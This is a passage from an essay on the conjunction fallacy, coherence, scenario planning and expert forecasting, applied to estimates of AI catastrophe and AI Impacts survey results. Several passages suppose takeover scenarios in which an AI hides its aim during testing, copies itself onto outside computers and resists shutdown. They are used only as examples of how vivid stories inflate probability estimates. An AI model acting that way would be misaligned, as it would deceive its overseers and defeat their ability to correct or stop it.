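1. The details illustrate a wider class of similar sequences.
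2. Readers understand this, so they are rating the whole class.
3. The class can be far more probable than the exact sequence.
4. A high rating is therefore not an error.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose a scenario has six independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is 1.6%, but the chance that at least four are right is 34%. If a survey doesn't specify how closely events must match the scenario, two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of more than 20.

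This defence can justify a high estimate for a scenario, but not one higher than the estimate for its outcome. If every version of the story ends with humans losing control, "something like this" can't be more probable than "humans lose control".

Writers also have a good reason to be specific, because a narrower forecast can be more useful even though it is less likely. Tversky and Kahneman, who gave an example about inflation, valued an uncertain statement by multiplying how informative it would be if true by the probability that it is true.

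### Details as reminders

A detail can also give readers information they had overlooked. Few people can see at a glance whether 8,051 is prime, and someone might reasonably put the chance that it isn't at 70%. Anyone who hears that it equals 83 × 97 can check the multiplication and be certain. The claim that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 is more specific than the claim that it isn't prime, yet people who hear it are right to be more confident.

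Naming a cause of catastrophe might help in the same way, by reminding people of a route they had missed. If so, the forecasters in Istanbul who read about an invasion of Poland may have given the better answer, because the others hadn't thought of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called the Californian earthquake a "reminder" of how a devastating flood could happen.

If a scenario works as a reminder, it should also raise the reader's estimate for the outcome. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to humans losing control, then reads a takeover scenario and gives that scenario a 3% chance. They should now put loss of control at 3% or more. If they still say 1%, the reminder defence doesn't justify their estimates. It also doesn't justify the rankings of people who saw both statements side by side and still ranked the longer one as more likely.

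A reminder also corrects the estimate only for the route it names. Someone who reads about takeover and never about gradual loss of control may end up with a better estimate of total risk but a worse idea of which route is more likely.

In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) go further and argue that the conjunction rule doesn't apply when people expect to learn something from an event. They asked 191 computer science students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and a feminist. When the question presented her as a person, 64% chose the longer description, compared with 39% when it presented her as a record that a filter had picked from a social media database. Maguire and colleagues think people judge how likely such a statement is by how little it would surprise them. For example, four heads in a row are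 more surprising than four heads followed by two tails, because the longer sequence looks more random.

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman used the same coin sequences to argue the opposite, that it would be absurd to bet on the longer sequence because it is less surprising. Maguire and colleagues accept that a bet on a combination of events can't pay out more often than a bet on one of them, but reply that people don't bet when others may know more than they do. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe is in effect placing a bet, so it needs a probability, not a measure of surprise.

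### Measuring coherence

To test whether coherence indicates truth, philosophers first need an exact definition of it. In 1999 the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed this measure for two claims, A and B:

Coherence = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The result is 1 if the claims are unrelated, more than 1 if each makes the other more likely, and less than 1 if each makes the other less likely. The table shows the result for three pairs of claims, using invented probabilities.

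| Claims A and B | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems deceive their testers; drought ruins a wheat harvest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1 |
| AI systems deceive their testers; AI systems copy themselves onto outside computers | 20% | 20% | 12% | 3 |
| The same two AI events, both in 2031 | 5% | 5% | 3% | 12 |

Coherence rises with each row, but the two claims together are always less probable than either one alone. The last pair, the most coherent, is the least probable. Specific claims can score high on coherence because the formula divides by their separate probabilities, which are small.

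Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*, recounts an illustration from Shogenji. Someone who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sleep sometimes and that someone somewhere is humming a tune is very likely right about everything, although these beliefs are unrelated. The beliefs that make up medical science fit together tightly, but some are almost certainly wrong.

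Shogenji still thought that coherence could be a guide to truth if the comparison was fair. If multiplying the claims' separate probabilities gives the same figure for two sets, as in the first two rows of the table, the more coherent set is always more probable. Olsson objected that the measure depends on those separate probabilities, so there is no good reason to hold them fixed. Holding them fixed would be like studying how lifestyle affects blood pressure while making everyone eat the same diet.

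Shogenji's restricted comparison can still help forecasters. If the steps of two five-step scenarios are equally likely when taken separately, the scenario whose steps make each other more likely is the more probable one.

### Witnesses who agree

Coherence is more convincing when the matching claims come from separate sources. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are so many possible false stories that the witnesses would rarely tell the same one by chance.

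Suppose one of 100 people committed a theft. Each witness names the thief 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 people at random. If one witness names John, the probability that John did it rises from 1% to 30%. If a second, independent witness also names John, it rises to 95%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, this reasoning requires the witnesses to be independent, so that neither one's report influences the other's. If the second witness just repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%. Each report must also have some credibility of its own. If both witnesses pick names at random, their agreement leaves the probability at 1%.

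In 1985, the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that agreement between independent witnesses is enough reason to believe them, even if none of them is credible individually. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved him wrong under the standard definition of independence, though Huemer later came to doubt that definition.

### Coherence is an imperfect guide even with good sources

Two proofs show that more coherent reports are not always more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and partly reliable. In one, from 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared two sets of three claims. The first set is more probable than the second if the sources are less reliable, but less probable if they are more reliable. A coherence measure ignores how reliable the sources are, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one.

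Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who make the same claim. Some measures of coherence depend on how probable the claim was to begin with. For any such measure, Olsson showed that there is some level of trust in the witnesses at which the more coherent case is less likely to be true.

A measure of coherence can still be useful even though these proofs rule out a perfect one. Hartmann and Trpin simulated random sets of two to seven claims and checked whether coherence could distinguish the sets in which every claim was true. All four measures they compared did better than chance. However, they included only claims that had some true evidence in their favour. For example, "Mary lives on a farm" supports "Mary has a little lamb", even if she actually keeps some other animal. They added this condition because a set of claims, such as a fairy tale, can be coherent without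 any connection to reality.

*Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* (Shogenji, 2007) proposes that coherence seems to indicate truth because greater coherence is a sign of stronger evidence for each individual claim, and that the coherence itself adds nothing. If so, a forecaster who can directly examine the evidence for each step of a scenario doesn't also need to consider how well the steps fit together.

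### Trust that likely details earn

Bovens and Hartmann also used source reliability to defend the conjunction error. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) explain in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* that a source gains credibility when it reports something likely, which makes its unlikely claims easier to believe too.

When a listener is unsure whether a source is reliable, two claims from that source can be more believable together than one of them would be if the source made it alone. Suppose the source has a 50% chance of being fully reliable, and otherwise asserts any claim half the time, whether or not it is true. If the source makes only one claim, which the listener had thought 20% likely, the listener should raise that probability to 43%. If the source also makes an unrelated claim that the listener had thought 90% likely, the probability that both are true is 52%.

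The 43% and the 52% are based on different evidence, so they don't break the conjunction rule. A listener who has heard both claims should give the unlikely one 53%, slightly more than the 52% for the combination.

The model predicts that adding another likely statement to a combination will make conjunction errors more common, and adding an unlikely one will make them less common. Jarvstad and Hahn tested this on 60 students with a problem similar to the Linda problem. The error rate was 60% for the original combination, 60% with a likely statement added and 45% with an unlikely one. With only 20 students in each group, the lower figure could be due to chance. The test was also imperfect because students did not consider the "likely" addition especially likely.

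Three experiments in Jarvstad and Hahn's *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011) also gave the model little support. Participants judged a source's reliability by how likely its statements were, but their error rates did not change as the model predicted.

Readers of an AI scenario may also trust its author more if the opening describes recent events accurately. This is reasonable only to the extent that an unreliable author would have got the opening wrong, and anyone can look up recent events.

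### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it is the best explanation of what they have observed. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that "best" could mean either the likeliest explanation, which is most probably true, or the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2010) quotes Lipton's summary: "Likeliness speaks of truth; loveliness of potential understanding." The two can differ partly because likeliness depends on all the available evidence in a way that loveliness doesn't.

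Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, quotes Lipton's view that inference to the best explanation treats the loveliest explanation, the one offering the deepest understanding, as the likeliest to be true, so Lipton was not warning against lovely explanations. Saying only that scientists choose the likeliest explanation would tell us little about how they recognise it. According to *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an outline of the argument, Lipton compared it to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals.

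An AI takeover scenario can be lovely in this sense, because one hidden aim can explain why a system behaved well during testing, copied itself and resisted being shut down. But whoever writes the scenario invents these behaviours along with the aim, whereas a physician who explains three symptoms with one disease is explaining symptoms that a patient really has. The neat explanation is therefore no evidence that any of this will happen. Lipton's argument could support the scenario only where the scenario explains something people have already observed, for example if testers have caught existing systems deceiving them.

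### When one team writes every part

A scenario by a single author doesn't meet the independence condition. The author chooses the fourth step because it follows from the third, so the steps will fit together whether or not they are likely to happen. In the theft example, this is like one witness giving a long statement. If the witness could have made up all the further details to fit, the probability that John did it stays at 30%.

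Adding authors helps most if they work separately. If five forecasters discuss a scenario until they agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the scenario is likely. It would be stronger evidence if they had first written separate forecasts that matched.

Even separate forecasts may not be fully independent. Madsen and colleagues studied how people revise their beliefs when sources are partly dependent because they share a background. AI researchers could all describe a takeover because they have read the same essays, and treating each forecast as independent evidence would then overstate the support for that scenario.

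The coherence of such a scenario shows that its parts don't contradict one another, which is worth checking because a scenario that contradicts itself has a probability of zero. If each step is also feasible, the scenario shows that its outcome is possible, which matters to anyone who had ruled it out. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can establish feasibility and help set bounds on a probability. Carlsmith's lower bound is an example of such a bound.

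A scenario's coherence doesn't show how often events like the ones it describes happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard objection to coherence theories of justified belief is that any coherent set of beliefs has conceivable rivals that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. A skilled writer could produce ten coherent stories in which AI systems take over and only one in which institutions keep control, but that ratio would reflect the writer's choices rather than the likelihood of either outcome.

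## Does scenario planning improve or distort forecasts?

Scenario planning is one way to avoid relying on a single coherent story. Organisations describe a few futures that contradict each other, then check how their plans would turn out in each.

The strategist Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military. He described the future in stories written as if by someone living in it. Pierre Wack, a French oil executive, introduced the method at Shell in the early 1970s. His team had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 shock, which surprised most other energy companies. Many large firms then adopted scenarios too.

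Shell's planners begin by deciding which forces will drive change. They set aside whatever they can predict with confidence, combine the uncertain forces into seven to nine short sketches, and reduce these to two or three full scenarios. Managers then look for decisions that would work in all of them.

For this to work, managers have to take seriously some futures they had dismissed. The experiments on imagining and explaining outcomes suggest that this will also make those futures seem more likely, so an exercise meant to widen people's thinking could distort their forecasts. Shell's success doesn't settle whether scenario planning improves forecasts, because one company's results can't show what its managers would have predicted without it.

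### Why planners leave out the probabilities

Scenario planners usually attach no probabilities to their scenarios. If they did, managers might plan only for the scenario with the highest probability.

In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, a talk on energy and climate forecasting, Granger Morgan points out that a scenario with exact values for every year has zero probability, because it is a single line through a continuous range of possible futures. Morgan adds that an interval can have a probability. For example, a forecaster can usefully estimate how likely emissions are to fall between two levels in 2050.

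Planners may also decline to give a probability because they feel they would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Constantino and Weber (2021) describe climate change as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know the probability distributions of the key variables and the process that produces the outcomes is itself changing.

Critics reply that if planners leave out probabilities, readers will supply their own. Anyone deciding how much to spend on flood defences has to give some weight to each future, even if they never write it down. A reader of four scenarios might give each a 25% chance, or give most of the weight to whichever is easiest to picture. If the reader weights them equally, the probability they give each kind of outcome depends on how many scenarios of that kind the planners wrote.

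### Wider ranges and more confidence

Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol tested in 1987 whether multiple scenarios made people's sales forecasts more accurate, and found no evidence that they did.

Paul Schoemaker reported a different benefit in 1993. In his experiments, working through scenarios about an uncertain quantity tended to widen the range that people expected to contain it. Schoemaker considered this an improvement because such ranges are usually too narrow and miss the truth more often than people expect. He suggested that scenarios counter this overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes a detailed but unlikely future believable and so makes people less sure of the future they had expected.

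Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) measured the width of people's forecast ranges and asked how confident they were in their forecasts. Reading scenarios raised confidence. People who read several scenarios with different outcomes also gave wider ranges, so they recognised more uncertainty even as they felt surer of their forecasts. Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors were also most confident when they heard both sides in story order. A forecaster who feels better informed after a scenario exercise may therefore be no better at forecasting.

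In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory, with transport experts who were judging long-range investments during scenario workshops. The experts' opinion of an investment rose or fell according to how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered, so an expert who works through only one scenario may leave with a judgment tilted towards it. Working through several scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident, but it moved them towards more flexible investments. That could be a sensible response to uncertainty even if their forecasts were no more accurate.

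None of these researchers asked experts for the probabilities of a complete set of rival outcomes, which have to add up to 100%.

### Canada, Japan and the open-minded expert

In *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2017) sorts political experts into two types. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and adapt as events change. Foxes generally forecast better. Tetlock then tried scenario exercises on both types, which one might have expected to make the hedgehogs think more like foxes.

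The experts considered possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including ways Canada might break up. In a summary for Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan reports that their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely to them, and their totals on the Canadian question averaged 158%.

Tetlock's explanation was that an expert starts with a vague idea, such as Canada's disintegration, and turns it into a plot in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta "flirts with the United States". As each plot becomes more vivid, the expert finds it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind. Support theory predicts the same excess when people judge possibilities one at a time.

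LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, lists what made the effect stronger:

- It was greater for experts on the subject than for "dilettantes", who were professionals judging something outside their field.
- It was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.
- It was greater for foxes than for hedgehogs.
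- More detail made it worse.

The first of these findings conflicts with Hirt and Markman's baseball study, in which knowledgeable fans were less affected. One possible reason is that a specialist on Canada can think of a plausible next step for almost any story about the country, while an outsider soon runs out of ideas. Like those specialists, AI researchers know a lot about their subject but have few or no past cases to check a story against, so their expertise might make them more susceptible to a detailed scenario.

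Scaling all the figures down corrects a total above 100% but leaves their proportions unchanged. In this invented example, an expert's estimates also add up to 158% after the exercise, and the estimates for change have grown the most.

| Future | Before | After the exercise | After scaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 76% | 48% |
| Quebec alone leaves | 10% | 30% | 19% |
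| Several provinces leave | 10% | 27% | 17% |
| Some other kind of break-up | 10% | 25% | 16% |

This expert first gave a break-up a 30% chance and ends by giving it 52%, yet the final numbers look consistent. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's team pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to go back to their estimates from before the exercise, while foxes, much as this expert did, moved towards the proportions they had reached during it. A researcher who checks only whether an expert's probabilities add up could miss the distortion.

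The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Caplan writes that foxes who specialised in the topic made this error most. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, foxes took the scenarios seriously and their scores got worse, while hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories and their scores stayed the same.

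LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and that evidence depends partly on luck. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If they had voted the other way, experts who had raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked wise. The total probability of 158% would still have been an error, because the outcomes were mutually exclusive.

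Scenarios did help with memory. People tend to recall their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. LeCompte reports that when experts reconsidered how events might have gone, given the conditions of the time, their recollections moved partway back to their actual predictions. But when they imagined alternative histories in detail, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and foxes again made the larger error.

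Tetlock's exercises show that experts overrate detailed scenarios of change in their own field. One such scenario, the break-up of Canada, has politicians, conflict and a decisive moment. Tetlock did not compare it with an equally large change that lacked these elements, so it is unknown whether the experts would have resisted a plotless scenario better.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

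People can also learn to write scenarios with this error in mind. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training before a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

The scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change, write incoherent scenarios or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A second group had probability training, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. A third group had no training.

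Forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and two is the worst possible score. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

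If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. The table shows average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
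| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. Both differences were statistically significant, but the gains from scenario training were small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores about 0.44 by giving the correct answer a 53% chance and about 0.41 by giving it 55%.

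In these two groups, scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had little news to go on. By the middle weeks its average advantage had disappeared, perhaps because everyone could see how events were developing. Forecasting AI catastrophe is more like forecasting in the first week than in the last, which is a point in favour of scenarios. But the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked.

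The training combined imagining futures with warnings about the errors this causes, so the result can't show that imagining futures helped. The warnings or the decision trees may have produced all of the improvement. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the most effective methods from the first and dropped scenario training.

Forecasters also need to notice how much a question covers. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock says regular forecasters find it hard to distinguish the chance that the Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad would fall within six months from the chance that he would fall within twelve. The longer period includes the shorter one, so his fall within twelve months must be at least as likely. Someone absorbed in a story about Assad's fall may think about how it would happen and forget the time limit.

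### Storylines for the world's emissions

The longest public argument about scenarios without probabilities has been in climate research. The earliest climate scenarios were hard to mistake for forecasts. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) describes how scientists supposed that the concentration of carbon dioxide would double, or rise by 1% a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, later used scenarios to project the future as well as to explore scientific questions.

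In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios with storylines about population, technology and economic growth. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, had urged the expert group to estimate how likely each scenario was. He accepted that leaving out probabilities avoided a fruitless debate, but argued that policy analysts needed them to judge how serious the effects of warming might be, and would otherwise have to work out the implied probabilities themselves. The group instead expressed "no preference" among its scenarios.

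Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, defended that decision. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but that nobody can repeat a society's development. Future emissions also depend on what people choose to do, perhaps after reading the scenarios, so a forecast of high emissions could help bring about policies that prove it wrong.

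Schneider's prediction about readers soon came true. In 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper estimated the probability of different amounts of warming by treating the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. They stated this assumption openly, but the IPCC had not meant that the scenarios were equally probable when it expressed no preference among them.

Journalists also treated the scenarios as forecasts. By 2008, numerous news articles had suggested that emissions were rising faster than expected, on the grounds that they were outpacing the scenarios. In *Are Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rising More Rapidly Than Expected?*, a briefing for the US Congress, Leggett and Logan (2008) objected that such short-term comparisons "miss the mark".

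Morgan criticizes the storylines themselves. In 2008, he and David Keith, another energy and climate researcher, had argued that the more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems and the harder it is for readers to imagine other routes to the same outcome. For example, a reader who has read one account of how emissions could triple may overlook several others that are just as likely. Scenarios meant to widen people's view of the future would then make them overconfident.

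Some advocates of scenarios consider this persuasive power an advantage. Morgan quotes Larry Gregory, one of the researchers who had asked people to imagine being arrested. Gregory wrote that practitioners can use scenarios to strengthen a group's expectation that an event will occur, which "can be useful for gaining acceptance of a forecast".

As an alternative, Morgan recommends bounding analysis. An analyst picks a quantity, such as electricity demand in 2050, and makes one list of every development that could make it very high and another of every development that could make it very low. Critics then repeatedly review and revise both lists. This produces a range of values without a story and directs attention to the many routes that could lead to the same outcome.

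Morgan's evidence that scenarios cover too little comes from energy forecasts. One of his students, Lynn Kaack, studied past errors in the US government's coal forecasts and found that those errors implied a considerably wider range of outcomes than the government's scenarios covered. This shows that the scenarios were too narrow, but not that storylines were the reason, since forecasters who just extend a trend also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The rest of his case relies on laboratory findings about availability, and he reports no experiment in which readers of an emissions storyline gave a higher probability than people who saw only its figures.

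A later set of IPCC scenarios suggests that a plot isn't necessary for this kind of mistake. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) explains that these "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) assume different concentrations of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The highest, RCP8.5, became widely known as "business as usual", and many readers took it for the likely result of doing nothing. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this label was misleading. A pathway of concentrations has no actors or turning point, so the label must have had much of the influence that critics attribute to stories.

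The argument over RCP8.5 continues. A critic of Hausfather, published by AEI, a Washington think tank, complains that researchers now often cite Hausfather and Peters to justify using the pathway as a "worst case". Hausfather still regards RCP8.5 as plausible but less likely than it once seemed. Using it as a worst case can be legitimate, because an analyst may want to know the effects of an unlikely but very damaging future. *The Scenario Culture* defends extreme scenarios for that purpose. It becomes a mistake when someone treats the result as what they should expect to happen, and presenting a scenario without a probability does nothing to prevent this.

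Climate scientists still use storylines. The MIT Climate Portal describes the current ones, called "shared socioeconomic pathways", each of which researchers pair with one or more concentration pathways. In the "sustainability" storyline, countries cooperate more and people consume less, and the very likely range of warming by 2100 is 1.0 to 2.4°C. That range is conditional on the world following this storyline, and a reader who forgets this could take it as a forecast of actual warming.

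Some researchers want more scenario work instead of more precise numbers. Derbyshire and Morgan (2022; a different Morgan) make a case for scenario planning in a climate emergency in *Is seeking certainty in climate sensitivity measures counterproductive*. But a collection of scenarios can be biased even if nobody misreads any of them. *Decarbonising the UK revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on two decades of British energy scenarios, lists "selective optimism of scenario imagination" and "missing people" among its themes. Comparing scenarios won't reveal a hopeful assumption that all of them share.

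### Probabilities for Israel's foreign minister

Attaching probabilities to scenarios doesn't guarantee that the probabilities will be good or that anyone will use them. In early 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was trying to negotiate an agreement between Egypt and Israel. The CIA had warned that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Yigal Allon, Israel's foreign minister, doubted this and asked for an independent analysis. Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, describe the report they prepared for him. Zvi Lanir led a research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was already studying errors of judgment.

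Lanir and Kahneman defined five outcomes of the talks. The talks could succeed, or they could fail because of Egypt's demands for itself, Egypt's demands on behalf of other Arab states, or Israeli rigidity. In the fifth outcome, the Americans gave up early without blaming anyone. Lanir and Kahneman also listed 22 events that might keep a leader awake at night, such as an all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan or the loss of oil supplies from Iran. Each event had to be defined clearly enough that someone who could see the future would know whether it had happened.

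Nineteen analysts, academics and ministry staff estimated the probability of each event by the end of 1975 under the different outcomes. Graduate students trained by Kahneman conducted the interviews, which lasted three hours on average. To help the experts choose a number, the interviewers described a wheel of fortune and asked whether they would rather bet on the event or on the wheel. Analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as the others.

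On average, the experts thought the talks would make no difference to 12 of the 22 events, that seven depended on whether the talks succeeded, and that three depended on how they failed. The main harm they expected from failure was a higher chance of war, although they did not consider war very likely.

Neither reader cared much about the numbers. When the ministry's director-general saw how failure would affect the probability of war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman were shocked, because a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is enormous. The minister politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder.

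Three decades later, Lanir and Kahneman looked at the estimates again and decided they were deeply flawed. Many were implausibly close to 50%. The experts had also been asked how likely each event was if the talks failed, but they seem to have answered the easier question of whether failure would directly cause it. They said failure would make war more likely, and would surely have agreed that war would threaten fragile governments in the region. Yet they said failure would not change the chance of a new regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia.

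This inference is weaker than it looks, because an indirect effect can be very small. Suppose that failure raises the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and that war raises the chance of a regime falling from 10% to 30%. The chance that the regime falls is then:

If the talks succeed: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

If the talks fail: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

An expert who ignored a difference of two percentage points would have made only a minor mistake. Lanir and Kahneman's explanation may still be right, and many small indirect effects can add up.

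In an AI takeover scenario, the system's aim leads directly to the attack, but in an accumulative scenario, control is lost gradually through a chain of indirect effects. If experts do tend to consider only direct causes, they might see no link between AI replacing workers and voters losing their influence. This is an inference from 19 people's judgments about the Middle East.

Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis because the readers ignored the numbers, and Lanir lost faith in numerical probabilities because the experts found them so hard to produce. Both still liked the short format and thought that changes in experts' estimates over time could be informative even if the estimates themselves were poor. Tetlock was more hopeful about numbers. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with judgments of how likely each one is.

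### When more possibilities help

Schoemaker's wider ranges and Tetlock's inflated totals could both arise because people come to believe in futures they had neglected. Someone who states a range for the oil price can express this by widening it, which leaves less probability for the middle. An expert who rates each of Canada's futures separately can raise one estimate without lowering any other, and nothing in the task makes them notice that the total has grown.

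Even if scenario exercises consistently raised people's estimates, they would help only those who started too low. Suppose the true probability of some AI catastrophe is 3%, and working through a scenario triples everyone's estimate. A researcher who starts at 0.5% moves to 1.5%, which is closer to the truth. A colleague who has already spent years on such scenarios moves from 10% to 30%, which is further from it. LeCompte reports that forecasters in Tetlock's wider study overestimated the probability of change even without a scenario exercise, and that experts did so more than dilettantes.

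## Do AI experts rate a specific catastrophe above a more general one?

In its surveys, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers a pair of questions much like the pair about US–Soviet relations that Tversky and Kahneman gave to forecasters in Istanbul. AI Impacts wanted to know what researchers expect from advanced AI and did not design the questions to test the conjunction rule.

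AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received full or partial responses from 738 people who had recently published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting disempowerment of humanity. Another group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Such systems could only come from AI advances, so the second catastrophe is one form of the first and can't be more probable. Yet the median answer was 5% for AI advances and 10% for inability to control AI.

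AI Impacts itself pointed out the inconsistency and suggested that it could be due to noise, since different people had answered each question, or to representativeness, which Tversky and Kahneman had used to explain the Linda problem.

AI Impacts asked both questions again in autumn 2023, when it surveyed 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. It added a version that limited the catastrophe to the next 100 years. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for both years.

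| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

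The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures the spread of the answers. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

AI has advanced so much since 2023 that researchers might now give probabilities quite different from these, but the gap between the two wordings is still useful evidence about how they judge such questions. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026.

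### Could the gap be chance?

Two random groups of researchers would give slightly different averages even if the wording had no effect. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance differences. For the two questions in 2023, it is:

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) = 1.19 percentage points

The averages differed by 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys. The true difference is plausibly between about 0.9 and 5.5 points.

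In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points because the groups were so small. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, so AI Impacts was right to mention noise. If the true difference is 3.2 points, a survey with about 150 people in each group would detect it only about one time in five. Noise became a much weaker explanation when the larger survey found a gap in the same direction.

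The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, because no other version had a median of 10%. If 10 of its 661 respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, its median would have fallen below 10%. The means, which give a better idea of the effect, were about a fifth higher for the narrower catastrophe than for the broader one.

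Even equal averages would have been a mistake, unless respondents thought loss of control was the only way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Someone could also use AI to engineer a virus, for example. If loss of control accounted for two thirds of the risk, the average for the narrower question should have been 10.8%. The actual average was 19.4%, which is 1.8 times as high.

### A cause and a deadline

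The 100-year limit also narrows the original question, but it lowered the average by 1.8 points instead of raising it. The drop could be due to chance. It could also be roughly the right size, since respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. Researchers who expect such machines that soon may also expect most of the danger to fall within a century.

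The phrase "human inability to control" AI gives a reason why a catastrophe would happen, while a deadline only rules out some possibilities. If naming a cause makes an outcome seem more likely, as it did in Istanbul, only the phrase about control should raise estimates, which fits the 2023 results.

These results are not evidence that experts prefer good stories, however. The question about control doesn't mention a company, a hidden aim or a failed attempt to shut a system down, and its wording fits a gradual loss of control as well as a takeover. It specifies a cause but not a sequence of events, like the question about oil prices in Istanbul.

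### Did respondents misread the question?

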